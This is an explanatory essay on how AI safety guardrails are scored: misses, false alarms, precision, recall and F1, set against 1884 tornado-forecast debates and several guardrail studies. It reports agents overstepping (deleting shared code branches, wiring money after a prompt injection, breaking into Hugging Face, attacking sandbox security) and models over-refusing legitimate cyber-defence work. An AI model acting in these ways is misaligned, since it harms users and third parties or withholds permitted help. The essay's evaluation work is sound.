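# Fired, silent or over-fired: scoring missed triggers and false alarms in AI safety filters

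## What the three verdicts record and what they leave out

A guardrail, or safety filter, checks the text entering an AI system, the text leaving it, or the actions the system takes. If it finds something the operator's policy forbids, it can block, change or flag it, or pass it to a person. Developers test guardrails by comparing what a guardrail did with what the policy required, and the simplest score has three verdicts. When the policy calls for action, a guardrail has fired if it acts and is silent if it does nothing. It has over-fired if it acts when the policy doesn't call for action. Statisticians call these outcomes hits, misses and false alarms, and weather forecasters were already arguing about how to count them in the 1880s.

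OpenAI publishes an open-source package of guardrails for developers who build on its models. One built-in check looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Others look for personal data, links to unapproved sites, and workplace-inappropriate text in the model's output. When a check trips, the package raises an error that the developer's program has to handle.

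Guardrails on actions matter for agents, which are models that run commands and use other software on a person's behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) examines shell commands, web requests and similar steps before they run. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches of a code repository, and the agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. The classifier is meant to block such commands, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode by default since August 2026.

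A guardrail in this sense is separate from the model behind it. Developers also train models to decline requests themselves, and a user who gets a refusal usually can't tell whether it came from the guardrail or the model. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a test set of prompts, models' written reasoning and final answers, and ran 18 guardrail models on it. In one case, a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model's reasoning describes ways of concealing it, but its final answer is a refusal. A filter that passed the prompt as safe was silent, even though the user got nothing harmful. A filter that passed the final answer was correct. Each verdict therefore has to be recorded with the component and the piece of text it applies to. A team that checks only whether harm reached the user will credit the filter with refusals that came from the model. Over-refusal,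 which means declining a legitimate request, can also be attributed to the wrong component, because either the filter or the model may be the cause.

### Three labels, four cells

Each verdict depends on two yes-or-no questions: was the trigger condition (whatever the policy says should make the guardrail act) present in the case, and did the guardrail act?

| | Trigger condition present | Trigger condition absent |
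|---|---|---|
| Guardrail acted | Fired (hit, true positive) | Over-fired (false alarm, false positive) |
| Guardrail did not act | Silent (miss, false negative) | Correct silence (true negative) |

Two questions with two answers each make a table of four cells, but the three verdicts cover only three of them. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center, which scores its forecasts with the same table, calls the fourth cell "correct rejections". In a guardrail, nearly all ordinary traffic falls into this cell.

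The lack of a name for correct silence causes trouble because "silent", in everyday speech, covers both misses and correct silences. A log entry showing that the guardrail did nothing fits either one, so somebody has to read the message to tell which it was. "Silent" works as a verdict only if it means that the guardrail should have fired and didn't.

In everyday use, "over-fired" can also mean that a guardrail acted too strongly. Suppose a guardrail discards a customer's whole message because it contains a phone number, when redacting the number would have been enough. The guardrail had a reason to act, so the table counts the case as fired and doesn't record the excess. *Guardrails Evaluation*, the manual of a small testing tool, avoids this problem with test cases that name the expected response (block, allow, redact or alert). With plain yes-or-no labels, evaluators have to add a written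 note when an action was justified but too strong.

### How a test stores the expected answer

To fill in the table, a tester must first write down what the guardrail should do. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* shows a common way to do this. Each line of the test file holds an identifier, the text to check, and a field named `expected_triggers`, which marks each listed guardrail true or false. In the tool's own example, the text is a sentence containing an email address, and the field marks "Contains PII" (personally identifiable information) true and "Moderation" false.

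When the test runs, each guardrail returns a result with its own yes-or-no field, which OpenAI names `tripwire_triggered`. Comparing the label with this field gives the verdict. If both are true, the verdict is fired, and if both are false, the guardrail was correctly silent. If only the label is true, the verdict is silent, and if only the field is true, it is over-fired. Because each label belongs to a single guardrail, one message can produce several verdicts. On the email sentence, the personal-data check might fire correctly while the moderation check over-fires.

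The format also works for actions. In another of the tool's examples, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo. The agent calls a weather function, then calls a second function that wires 100,000 to an account. The prompt-injection guardrail should trigger here. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. The agent's reply to the user mentions only the temperature, so a check on the reply alone would have missed the transfer.

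Some cases are harder to label with a single true or false. A later version of OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* can check a conversation turn by turn, and its sample conversation opens with a harmless remark about doing research and only later asks the model to drop its guidelines. The record has one label for the whole conversation, so it doesn't show at which turn the guardrail should have acted. OpenAI's result record also has a separate field for checks that failed to run. A tester who ignores that field will count crashes as silence or correct silence, depending on the label, even though the guardrail never judged the text.

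In its basic mode the tool reports precision, recall and F1. None of the three uses the fourth cell.

### The rates

Each measure divides one part of the table by another, and most confusion about the measures comes from losing track of the denominator. Suppose 100,000 messages pass through a guardrail, and 200 of them should trigger it. If the guardrail catches 90% of those 200 and acts by mistake on 1% of the other 99,800, the result is 180 fired, 20 silent, 998 over-fired and 98,802 correct silences.

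| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (fired + silent) / all cases | 0.2% |
| Miss rate | silent / (fired + silent) | 10% |
| Recall | fired / (fired + silent) | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | over-fired / (over-fired + correct silence) | 1% |
| Precision | fired / (fired + over-fired) | 15.3% |
| F1 | 2 × fired / (2 × fired + over-fired + silent) | 26.1% |
| Accuracy | (fired + correct silence) / all cases | 98.98% |

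Prevalence is the share of traffic in which the trigger condition is present. Recall is one minus the miss rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two, so it is low here despite 90% recall. If "silent" were used loosely for every case in which the guardrail did nothing, the total in this example would be 98,822 instead of 20.

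With a 1% false-alarm rate, about 85% of this guardrail's activations are wrong because the harmless pool is so large. One percent of 99,800 is 998 false alarms, compared with 180 correct activations. For half of the activations to be correct with the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.18%.

Accuracy is misleading here because it ranks a filter that never acts above the filter that catches nine in ten of the messages it should. The filter that never acts gets 99,800 of the 100,000 messages right, so it scores 99.8%, compared with 98.98% for the other.

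Precision and F1 change with prevalence even when the guardrail stays the same. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, 57% of the prompts are unsafe. On that mix, the guardrail from the example, still with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, would have a precision of about 99% and an F1 of about 94%, compared with an F1 of 26% in the example. Wu and colleagues call F1 a reliable indicator of whether safety judgments are correct, which seems fair for ranking guardrails on one fixed set of prompts. They report an F1 of 91.17% on prompts for a guardrail model called PolyGuard-8B, but an operator can't tell from that figure what share of PolyGuard's activations would be right in traffic where two messages in a thousand are harmful. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, used an average F1 over three open datasets as its headline number for guardrails, and noted that the field has no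 common standard for evaluating them.

F1 also doesn't show which of the two errors a guardrail makes. In Mozilla.ai's test, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a guardrail listed as Deepset had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.64 on emails with planted instructions, which gives an F1 of 0.78. It was never silent on an attack, but more than a third of its activations were false alarms. A guardrail with the two numbers swapped would also have an F1 of 0.78, but it would miss more than a third of the attacks and never raise a false alarm.

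Sometimes precision can't be calculated from the published numbers. Anthropic reports that the Claude Code classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user asked for, and raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by its own staff. The two rates come from separate collections of cases, and neither collection gives the prevalence of dangerous actions in normal use. To take two hypothetical prevalences, about 68% of blocks would be correct if one tool call in a hundred were dangerous, and about 17% if one in a thousand were. In a later test, Anthropic planted one clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions with paid testers. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The classifier's recall is impressive next to the testers', but the test can't measure false alarms because it consists entirely of dangerous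 commands.

All of these rates also apply to only one setting of the guardrail. Many guardrails compute a risk score for each case and act when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold turns some missed triggers into hits and some correct silences into false alarms, so each threshold has its own four-cell table, and the choice of threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. The benchmark mode of OpenAI's tool shows the results as a ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. This plot does include correct silences, because they are part of the denominator of the false-alarm rate.

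### Finley's tornadoes

The problem with accuracy has existed since people began scoring forecasts. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Usually twice a day, he forecast whether conditions in each district were favourable for tornadoes, and he published the results in July. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the figures into a four-cell table. Of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, 28 were correct and 72 were false alarms. When he forecast no tornado, he was right 2,680 times and wrong 23 times. Finley measured his success by the percentage of correct forecasts, which is 96.6% for the whole table.

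Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal with *Finley's Tornado Predictions*. According to Murphy, Gilbert objected that Finley had treated tornado and no-tornado forecasts as equally hard, when tornadoes were very rare. A forecast of no tornado on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time. A letter to *Science* that August, signed only "G.", had made much the same point about what "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could achieve.

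Finley's forecasts were much better than that comparison suggests. In *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, Ebert and Milne (2022) calculate how many tornadoes he would have hit by chance. Tornadoes appeared in 51 of the 2,803 cases, so 100 tornado forecasts made at random would have hit about 1.8 of them. Finley hit 28, about 15 times as many. The same calculation for the invented guardrail gives 2.4 hits by chance, compared with an actual 180. In both cases, accuracy is lower for the skilled predictions than for predictions made with no skill.

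Gilbert proposed leaving the correct forecasts of no tornado out of the score. His ratio is

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

and for Finley it is 28 / (28 + 23 + 72), or 22.8%. Somebody who never forecasts a tornado gets zero. For the guardrail in the example it is 180 / (180 + 20 + 998), or 15.0%, and the filter that never acts gets zero as well. The order has come out the right way round.

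Two measures with nearly the same name give very different results for Finley's table. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, calculates the standard scores from the same four counts. It gives a "false alarm ratio" of 72%, the share of his tornado forecasts that no tornado followed. The false-alarm rate, as defined in the table above, divides the 72 false alarms by the 2,752 cases without a tornado, which gives 2.6%. For the guardrail, the ratio is 84.7% and the rate is 1%. A vendor and a critic could each quote a different one of these figures as the "false alarm rate" without making an arithmetical mistake.

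In *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), Hazen scored the tornado predictions for June 1885 using categories much like the three verdicts. He counted 8 successful predictions, 32 unsuccessful ones and 13 failures to predict, with no entry for the quiet days. Gilbert's ratio came to 15%, by coincidence the same as in the invented example. Murphy reports that another writer, Curtis, got 21% for the same month. Since both men used the same ratio, they must have counted or pooled the cases differently.

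Later forecasters kept reinventing the ratio. Murphy traces it to the "threat score" of 1949, which was meant to keep correct forecasts of dry weather from dominating the results, and to the "critical success index" of 1975. If G is Gilbert's ratio, F1 equals 2G / (1 + G), so the two always rank guardrails in the same order. Much of present-day guardrail testing therefore relies on a choice that Gilbert made in 1884 and had doubts about himself.

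### Scoring without the correct silences

Leaving out the fourth cell has two advantages. The score no longer rewards a guardrail for the easy task of staying silent on thousands of harmless messages. It can also be calculated where correct silences are hard to count. Ebert and Milne cite the statistician Ian Jolliffe, who defends F1 for cases where the number of correct rejections is unknown, hard to define, or so large that it dominates most other measures.

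Correct silences are hard to count for agents because the unit is unclear. A chat filter's unit is obviously the message, but an agent's could be the command, the tool call or the whole session. Claude Code allows file reads, and edits inside the project folder, without calling the classifier. A tester who counted each of those as a correct silence would get a lower false-alarm rate even though the classifier's behavior hadn't changed. That choice doesn't affect Gilbert's ratio, as long as the tester counts the other three outcomes in the same way.

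The three counts leave out how much harmless traffic the guardrail let through. If the same 180 fired, 20 silent and 998 over-fired came with only 100 correct silences instead of 98,802, the guardrail would act on 90% of the messages that should trigger it and about 91% of those that shouldn't. That is very slightly worse than picking messages at random, yet Gilbert's ratio would still be 15.0%, precision 15.3% and F1 26.1%. Ebert and Milne make the general objection that the same value of such a score may be better than chance on one occasion and worse on another, and that you can't tell which without the count of correct silences.

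Gilbert saw a related weakness in his ratio, writing that it "falls far short of a just measure of success" because it varies with how common the event is. He therefore devised a second version that subtracts the hits expected by chance. The correction barely changes Finley's score, which drops from 22.8% to 21.6%, or that of the guardrail with 98,802 correct silences, which drops from 15.0% to 14.9%. The score of the guardrail with 100 correct silences falls just below zero, because it had slightly fewer hits than expected by chance.

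Ebert and Milne prefer recall minus the false-alarm rate, a measure that the philosopher C. S. Peirce published in November 1884 and that uses all four cells. Finley scores 0.52, the guardrail in the example scores 0.89, and the one that acts on nine-tenths of everything scores about −0.01. One of their reasons is that a forecaster's job is to fit the forecast to the weather. Precision, and F1 with it, starts from the forecasts and measures how many came true, which they consider the wrong way round for a measure of skill. That argument is weaker for guardrails because each activation affects somebody, perhaps a user whose message disappeared or a reviewer with a queue of alerts, and that person can sensibly ask what share of activations were correct.

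Peirce's measure has its own weakness when the event is rare, because correct negatives then dominate and the score approaches plain recall, as CAWCR notes. The guardrail scores 0.89 even though 998 of its 1,178 activations were wrong. In the example, one more miss lowers the score by 1/200 and one more false alarm lowers it by 1/99,800, so a miss is penalised 499 times as heavily as a false alarm. Ebert and Milne count the heavier penalty for misses as a merit because they have avalanches in mind. For a guardrail, the figure of 499 depends on how much harmless traffic happened to pass through, so it is unlikely to match the relative harm of the two errors.

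The meteorologist Wladimir Köppen, who reviewed Finley's data in 1893, concluded that no single number was enough to score the forecasts, and he favoured tables that compared forecasts with what happened. For a guardrail, such a table needs only four counts. Readers can calculate every measure above from those counts, but they can't calculate the false-alarm rate from precision, recall and F1 unless they also know the prevalence.

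## The case for treating missed triggers as the worse error

People who consider misses the worse error argue from the damage each error does, which none of the four counts measures. When a filter blocks a harmless request, the user mostly loses time, and can usually reword the request, complain or try another tool. The damage from a miss may be irreversible. If a filter lets an agent delete the only copy of a customer database, repairing the filter won't bring back the data.

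A miss can also hurt people who never chose to use the tool. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, based on tests it ran afterwards, it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Those safeguards evidently weren't in place during the test, so the case shows what can follow a miss but isn't itself one. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran the test, whereas a user annoyed by false alarms chose the product and can stop using it.

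Attackers also look for misses. They can make many attempts to get past a filter and need only one to work, so even a low miss rate may give poor protection.

### What a miss releases as models improve

The harm a filter prevents depends on what the model behind it can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other topics. It gave Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a few trusted partners. When a classifier fires in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers in Fable 5's place. A miss therefore gives the user Mythos 5's answer instead of Opus 4.8's, and the harm at stake is the difference between the two. Putting a more capable model behind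 the same classifier makes that difference larger.

Anthropic has some evidence of its size in biology. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence of rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams did better than every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. There were only six teams, and none worked without the model, so the exercise can't separate the model's contribution from the biologists' own skill. It was still the strongest sign in any single evaluation that the model might replace rare expertise.

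Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of replacing the few specialists who could develop novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It rates the catastrophic risk from such weapons as low, though higher than for any previous model. It acknowledges that at launch it prioritized the classifiers' robustness and coverage over their precision. According to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Because that share includes correct activations, it isn't a false-alarm rate.

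Anthropic said it chose this order of priorities so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. More work on the classifiers might have removed some false alarms without adding misses, so part of the burden on users may have resulted from the early launch. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model's hacking skills had grown, and again accepted that the classifiers would block some benign uses. Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than those on Anthropic's Opus 5.

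OpenAI made the same kind of choice with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated Critical for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, gives the rating as the reason for strengthening Astra's protections. Two days earlier, OpenAI had warned that extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

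In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra, and there were no other safeguards, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding within eight tries. Real attempts aren't independent, since some jailbreaks work repeatedly and others never do, and OpenAI also runs separate classifiers. Even so, a large gain in recall may not be enough if each success becomes much more valuable to the attacker.

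The argument is weaker for harm that the model causes on its own initiative than for misuse, where the intention comes from the user. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. If Astra behaves the same way in real use, a monitor would have fewer unauthorized actions to catch, although each could do more damage.

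Greater capability also justifies stricter filters only in the areas where the model has improved. Astra's skill at hacking is a reason to tighten a cyber classifier, but not a filter for swear words.

### Ranking guards by recall

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, apply the same priority to everyday content moderation. They ran 14 guard models on 79,331 texts and ranked them by recall, which they call the critical metric because missing harmful content poses a greater risk than flagging safe content. They measured no harm from either error, so this is an assumption of the test, although they present it as a finding. Recall also weights every miss equally, so a guard loses as much for passing a swear word as for passing a message about self-harm. Only 173 of the texts concern suicide or self-harm.

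Harsh and colleagues' top-ranked model, Qwen Guard, caught 84% of the unsafe texts, while GPT-OSS Safeguard, which is five times as large, caught 25%. They call models like GPT-OSS Safeguard dangerously "conservative", meaning slow to flag. Anthropic uses the word in the opposite sense when it says it tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively.

The paper doesn't give false-alarm rates, so the last two columns below are calculated from its recall, precision and sample counts. The final row adds an imaginary guard for comparison.

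| Guard | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | Recall minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46.0% | 0.38 |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31.2% | 0.46 |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25.1% | 0.44 |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 82.2% | 11.9% | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7.2% | 0.18 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 54.7% | 100% | 0 |

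Qwen Guard flagged nearly half of the texts labelled safe. When the 14 guards are ranked by recall minus the false-alarm rate, the measure Ebert and Milne prefer for weather warnings, it drops from first place to seventh, and Nemotron Safety leads. GPT-OSS Safeguard does badly on both rankings, so the criticism of guards that miss most harmful text still holds.

Qwen Guard's first place also depends on how its "controversial" label is counted. The model labels text safe, unsafe or controversial, and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, recall would have been 47% and the model would have ranked tenth. Their choice added about 16,200 hits and 14,100 false alarms, raising the false-alarm rate from 7% to 46%. They consider this trade-off justified for safety-critical uses. However, it added nearly one false alarm for each extra hit on a set where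 more than half the texts are unsafe, and ordinary traffic contains far more safe text that could trigger false alarms.

The test data can reveal over-firing on only one kind of text, because all 35,938 safe texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text with toxicity scores from an automatic tool. The other three sources contain no safe texts, so every guard's precision on them is automatically 100%. Harsh and colleagues labelled a text from RealToxicityPrompts unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. By their counts, 79% of the texts labelled safe scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so many of the false alarms are on borderline texts. But the published figures imply that Qwen Guard also flagged about a quarter of the 7,479 texts that scored 0.3 or less.

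This benchmark's safe texts don't include a set of harmless questions written to resemble dangerous ones, such as a nurse asking how much of a painkiller is lethal. A chatbot's filter has to handle such questions, but a guard could block all of them and still do well on the benchmark. Hu's more balanced *Safety-Flag* combines seven existing safety benchmarks into a test that gives equal attention to texts a moderator should and shouldn't flag, and reports whether the errors are missed triggers or false alarms.

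Whether a guard misses more often than it over-fires can depend on the test. In the table above, ShieldGemma has much higher precision than recall, which means it had more misses than false alarms. On the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, ShieldGemma models had much higher recall than precision. An operator who picked a guard because it tends to over-fire rather than miss might find that it does the opposite on their own traffic.

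Some researchers build a preference for recall into a single score. *CourtGuard*, a framework for adapting guardrails to new written policies, is one example: *CourtGuard* (2026) includes results on the F2 score, which weights recall twice as heavily as precision. In terms of the counts, the formula is

F2 = 5 × fired / (5 × fired + 4 × silent + over-fired)

so each miss adds four times as much to the denominator as each false alarm. The factor of four comes from the formula, and nobody derived it from the harm that the two errors do. On Harsh and colleagues' data, Qwen Guard would have an F2 of 80%, but the imaginary guard that flags everything would have 86%. A preference for recall therefore needs a limit on false alarms, or a test set with far more harmless text, to avoid rewarding a filter that blocks every message.

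### The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health

The argument from irreversible harm applies most directly to guardrails meant to reach people who might kill themselves. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions. It can show a banner headed "Help is available", with a link to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) checked when the banner appeared.

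The study used seven invented patients with suicidal thoughts. Each patient had two vignettes (short case descriptions), one with only symptoms and history and one that added objective findings such as laboratory results. Each of the 14 vignettes had 16 variants. These differed in the patient's race and sex, in whether they included a remark that could mislead the model about how serious the case was, and in whether they included an obstacle to care such as poor insurance. This produced 224 responses.

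The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes, and in none of the 160 responses to the other 10. One patient was a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette had no laboratory results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal results. The researchers judged the two versions identical in clinical severity. If a vignette about suicidal thoughts should always trigger the banner, the 16 responses to this patient that lacked it were missed triggers.

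Laboratory results didn't suppress the banner in every case. The *Peer Review File* published with the study gives the counts for another patient, who had daily suicidal thoughts but no method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses with objective findings and in 7 of 16 without them. It fired 39 times across the three vignettes with known counts, and between 1 and 16 times in the fourth vignette that triggered it. Across the whole test, it therefore fired in 40 to 55 responses and stayed silent in 169 to 184, a miss rate of 75% to 82%.

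This scoring assumes that the banner should appear for any suicidal thoughts. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, says in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that ChatGPT Health was meant to show the lifeline in high-risk situations. If the banner were meant only for those situations, leaving it out might be correct for the patient who only wished not to wake up. Leaving it out would be hard to defend for the 27-year-old, who got the banner every time until the blood results came in.

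The variants make the test look larger than it is. Sixteen versions of one story share nearly all of their wording, and the researchers describe such responses as clustered and non-independent. If the 160 silent responses had been independent, they would show with 95% confidence that the banner appears less than 2% of the time in such cases. If each vignette counts only once, ten silent responses are compatible with a rate of up to 26%. Even ten overstates the number of independent cases, because the ten vignettes describe only six patients. One of the journal's reviewers made a similar objection to the whole study, arguing that variations with little effect on the output don't amount to 960 real tests.

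The small number of vignettes also weakens the study's most alarming claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues call the pattern "paradoxically inverted relative to clinical severity" because the banner appeared for one of the six vignettes in which the patient had thought of a method, and for three of the eight others. If the four banners had been assigned to the 14 vignettes at random, at most one would have gone to those six about 41% of the time. In their reply to the reviewers, they say they found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity. The evidence supports calling the banner unreliable, but it doesn't establish that it appears more often for people in less danger.

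None of this can measure over-firing. If every vignette describes suicidal thoughts, there are no cases where the banner should not appear, so the false-alarm rate is undefined. A banner that appeared under every message, including questions about sunburn, would get a perfect score on this test. Detecting over-firing would have required vignettes such as a student writing about suicide prevention or a widow asking about grief, and a count of how often the banner appeared for them.

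That gap matters less for a banner than it would for a block. The banner appears below the model's answer and doesn't replace it, so a person shown an unneeded lifeline number loses very little, and someone who favors recall can reasonably accept many false alarms here. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, an inconsistent banner also keeps users from learning when to rely on it.

### Missed emergencies and the dispute over the format

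In the main part of the study, ChatGPT Health did make errors in both directions. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 vignettes across 21 medical fields, ran each in the same 16 variants and asked the tool to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Three doctors had set the right level. Among vignettes with a single right answer, the tool undertriaged in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It overtriaged in 83 of 128 responses to nonurgent cases (65%), mostly by one level, and sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

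False alarms were more common than misses, but the researchers call undertriage the more consequential error. In their view, a missed emergency may delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while overtriage mainly uses up medical care. The results fit that view, since the typical overtriaged patient got an unnecessary doctor's appointment. A yes-or-no score that counted only "go to the emergency department" as firing would hide those appointments, because all 83 overtriaged responses would be scored as correct silences.

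The 52% is fragile, though, because the 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes about two conditions. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, accounted for the other five. In explaining one asthma response, the model wrote that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of trouble breathing, but that this didn't prove respiratory failure. In an additional test with strokes, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, none of the tool's 128 responses undertriaged the patient.

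Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test itself produced much of the apparent undertriage. The original prompt required the model to choose a single letter from A to D using only the information in the message, even if it would normally ask a question first. They tested five other models on 17 scenarios, using both this format and messages like those a patient might type. Overall accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1% with the patient-style messages.

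The most striking result comes from the asthma case, in which the clinical content stayed the same and only the form of the answer changed, with 25 trials for each model and format. When GPT-5.2 had to pick a letter, it chose the emergency level 4 times, but in free text it recommended emergency care all 25 times. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25. Two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats. The forced choice therefore caused the misses recorded for the other three models, which gave sound advice in free text.

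Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so they can't show that the letter format caused its errors. One of their own results complicates that explanation. With the original study's exact prompts, including the forced choice, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants of both the asthma and the ketoacidosis case. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of the asthma variants and 9 of the ketoacidosis variants. Removing the restrictions from those prompts helped some models and hurt others. Language models also wrote the 17 scenarios, under a doctor's direction, and two of the five tested models graded the free-text answers.

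The reply is a good reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use. It doesn't show whether the tool does better or worse with real patients, who describe their symptoms less clearly but can answer follow-up questions.

The criticism of forced-choice answers is weaker against the banner result. A banner either appears or doesn't, so requiring a letter answer can't make the researchers miss one that appeared, though an exam-like prompt might affect whether it appears at all. Fraile Navarro and colleagues report no test of the banner. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran their additional banner tests on 27 January 2026, more than two weeks after the main study and possibly on a different version of the product. Mount Sinai said in February that the team planned to keep evaluating updated versions, so the counts above apply to ChatGPT Health as it was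 in its first month.

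## The case for treating over-firing as a safety failure too

Some people argue that wrongly blocking a user is a safety failure if the block withholds help that would have prevented harm. They dispute the assumption that a wrongly blocked user loses only a little time, which would make it reasonable to rank guardrails by recall. They also argue that the blocks fall unevenly. A filter that reacts to talk of hacking, sex or suicide will mostly inconvenience security staff, sex educators and people in distress, who need those words to do their work or describe their lives. Users who meet enough false alarms may start ignoring the guardrail or switch to a tool without one.

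Hugging Face ran into such blocks after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff sent the attack records to leading commercial models to find out what the intruder had done, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the records contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the guardrails couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The case shows that guardrails can over-fire on defenders in a real emergency, but the damage is unclear because the company doesn't say how much time the blocked requests wasted.

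### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues tried to measure how common such refusals are. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models. Their 2,390 requests come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. The students wrote the requests during the contest, whereas many tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts that researchers wrote to sound dangerous.

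The study covered three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%. By task, the rate was 43.8% for system hardening (tightening a system's settings against attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. No model refused a request about log analysis. These figures measure refusals by the models themselves, with no separate filter involved, and newer models may refuse more or less often.

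Because every request came from a legitimate defender, each refusal counts as a false alarm and the study can't detect misses. A model that never refused anyone, including attackers, would get a perfect score. Llama's low refusal rate could therefore reflect better judgment or weaker safeguards.

In Scale's blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) calls the 12.2% "outright refusal" and says that counting vague, unhelpful answers would raise it. In the paper, the 12.2% already includes those answers. A program, rather than people, labeled the full set by searching each response for phrases typical of refusals, including "I can't help" but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A complete and useful analysis of a virus would count as a refusal if it called the file potentially malicious, so the figure for malware analysis is especially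 prone to this error.

Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The program had marked 50% of them as refusals, the researchers marked 35%, and the two agreed on 80%. Those percentages imply that the program found 65 real refusals, missed 5 and raised 35 false alarms. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but whether that holds depends on how they chose the 200 responses. They call the sample random, yet a random draw from the whole set would have contained about 24 marked responses instead of 100. If they took half the sample from the marked responses and half from the rest, the five missed refusals would scale up to about 105 in the full set, which would roughly cancel the false alarms and leave the true rate near 12%. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they do cast doubt on the upper bound.

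In the study's best-known result, models refused 30.5% of requests containing a word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The study split the requests only by whether they contained a listed word, so the tasks in the two groups may differ too, although Campbell and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in meaning. The rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained a listed word, and that about 250 of the 291 refusals were of requests without one.

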